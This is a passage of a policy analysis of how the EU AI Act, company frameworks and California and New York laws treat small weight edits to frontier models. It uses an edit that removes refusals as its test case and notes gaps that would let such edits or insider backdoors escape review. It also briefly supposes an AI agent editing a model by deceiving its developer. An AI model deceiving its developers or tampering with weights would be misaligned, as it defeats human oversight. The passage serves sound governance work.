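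The Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A signatory must update its report on a model's risks if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include changes in a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities, so the harmful variant could require an update even though it adds no new ability. If a deliberate change makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change, and must give the updated report to the EU's AI Office.

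This is the strictest rule for the harmful variant, but its weakness is that it requires reasonable grounds, which a developer that ran no tests on the edit might not have.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document published in May 2026 to cover the company's legal duties, explains how OpenAI applies the Code. It uses the same "materially undermined" test. Its examples of what could meet the test include capabilities that change through further training, riskier uses and serious incidents, but not a change in propensities. OpenAI will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Between these reviews, it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example at "the release of an updated model". The test edit fits that example exactly, but "may" does not commit OpenAI to running any evaluation.

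The Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but does not specifically mention tampering. OpenAI commits to maintaining the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of its critical assets, and its listed protections for unreleased weights include approval by several people and detailed logging. The commitment to integrity covers tampering, but the document has no specific rule for edits by employees with write access to a checkpoint.

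### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply. The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". A frontier model therefore remains covered after a small weight edit.

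A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or one that it has "substantially modified". A large developer must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Under any sensible definition, an edit that corrects a fact would probably not count, but one that noticeably reduces refusals should. However, a developer could define the term by the amount of computing used, which would exclude every closed-form edit.

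A California State Assembly committee said in its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework, but the document does not contain the words "substantially modified", and its detailed test for updating a report applies to models subject to the EU Act. Anthropic has recommended wording like California's, under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". This wording also leaves open whether a weight edit counts as a substantial modification.

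SB 53 is clearer about security. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", and to follow that description. The requirement covers tampering by insiders, but it sets no minimum level of protection and does not cover edits that engineers have permission to make.

The duty to report is narrow. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A later analysis from the California State Assembly describes amendments that required actual harm for some kinds of incident. A company that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under this category. Another category might apply if an AI agent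 made the edit by deceiving its developer and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law, so the conclusions about the test case are similar under both. Its deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours.

Members of the US Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI, but these are still proposals and impose no duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

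The table shows whether the rules with the most detailed wording cover weight edits. None of these rules automatically requires a new evaluation when a developer changes a model's weights.

| Rule | New evaluation | Documentation | Notice | Security against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Only after a large rise in capability or internal risk | The next Risk Report, without a separate entry for the edit | Through the public report | Recommended to the industry; logging planned |
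| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Only if the model might reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Results for covered deployments | Public disclosure for major deployments | Security controls for models at High or above |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | If the case for accepting the risks is materially weaker | The provider must keep the technical file current | To the AI Office, if the risk report needs an update | "Adequate" protection |
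| SB 53 | According to the developer's own framework | A public report if the change is substantial | Usually only if someone is hurt | Measures against unauthorized modification |

### An outside company edits a downloaded model

The original developer's framework does not bind a company that downloads an open model, makes the same edit and sells a service based on the result. But the developer may have tested in advance what other people could do with the weights. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluations that match the access an attacker would have, including fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". Such tests could reveal what the model would do without its refusals, but they could not catch a mistake that the outside company later makes in its edit.

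Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out how much compute that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

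The test edit uses far less computing than the threshold for Marin's 535-billion-weight model. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active weight per token. With 23 billion active weights and 18 trillion tokens, training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the one-third threshold at 8.3 × 10²³. One chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 26 years to reach it. The test edit takes ten minutes, so the company could make it more than a million times and still be below the threshold. It is also unclear whether a calculation from a formula counts as training computing.

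The company would therefore have no duties as a model provider, even if its edit removed every refusal. The Commission calls the test indicative, which leaves it room to treat a small but powerful edit differently, but a company below the numerical limit has little reason to raise the question. The test can also err in the opposite direction, since a company that used 34% of the original training compute for fine-tuning would exceed the limit even if it barely changed the model.

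SB 53 does not cover the outside company either, because the company is not a frontier developer. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and downloading a model that someone else trained does not count.

Other EU rules may still apply because of how the company uses the model. If it builds the model into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the AI Act's test for "substantial modification" applies. That test depends on whether an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, and has no computing threshold. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under these rules, a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable for harm as if it had manufactured it. This gives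 the company a reason to test its edit, although nobody has to check the tests before release.

### Why laws count computing

Legislators find training computing attractive as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is a single number, and invoices for chips and electricity provide some evidence of it. Models trained with more computing also tend to be more capable. A high threshold spares small companies. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a "light-touch" law for the largest developers of the most powerful models, and Anthropic argues that transparency rules should not burden startups.

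These are good reasons to use computing power to decide which developers and models a law should cover, but not which changes to a covered model matter. An edited model gets nearly all its abilities from its parent's training, so the computing power used for the edit is almost no guide to what the model can do. It is also almost no guide to risk, because removing refusals takes very little computing power.

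SB 53 uses the amount of computing mainly to decide who is covered, and the test case stays within its scope. The Commission's one-third rule uses it to judge the modification itself, and so does not cover the test case. Lowering the fraction would not help much, because a limit low enough to cover a ten-minute edit would also cover almost every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model.

### What other triggers would cost

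A trigger based on behavior would address the harm directly. For example, a law could require a new risk assessment whenever a model complies with noticeably more harmful requests than before. But the developer would have to test every edit to find out whether the rule applied. A precise measurement takes about 9,600 requests, so a team that tried 200 edits a week and released two would need about 1.9 million requests a week to test them all, compared with 19,200 to test only the released ones.

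The rule would also need a fixed baseline. If the developer compared each edited model only with the version just before it, ten edits that each raised the rate by one point could all pass a two-point limit and together raise it by ten points. Comparing each edited model with the last fully evaluated checkpoint would prevent this. Neither comparison would catch a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests.

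A trigger based on release is easier to apply because nobody would need to guess the effect of an edit in advance. A covered developer would have to complete a change record and run a standard set of tests whenever it gave users a checkpoint with a different hash. An unrecorded change made after the final evaluation would break the rule regardless of its effect on the model's behavior.

The rule would treat even harmless changes, including routine quantization, as releases. It could delay an urgent repair, and a developer might leave a small fault in place to avoid the work. An exception for returning to an already approved checkpoint would partly solve this. The rule would also not cover edited models that a company uses only internally, for instance to train other models, unless it counted such uses as releases. Developers could still change behavior through the system prompt or the serving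 code without changing the weights.

A large company should be able to afford the tests. OpenAI already plans automated evaluations for covered models before deployment, and its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. Running a few thousand test prompts per release would cost very little by comparison. Full evaluations with outside experts cost much more, so a law could require them only when the standard tests show a material change.

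The same duty would be far harder to meet for the many individuals who share merged and quantized models online, most of whom have no staff to run evaluations. A workable rule could still use computing and revenue to determine which developers it covers, and require those developers to act when they release a model. Small publishers would remain exempt, as they mostly are now, and users of their models would have to rely on provenance and their own tests.

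Large developers could adopt this approach in California without a new law, because SB 53 lets them write their own criteria for a substantial modification. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That review need not cover the meaning of "substantially modified", so the developers' own wording may matter more for weight edits.
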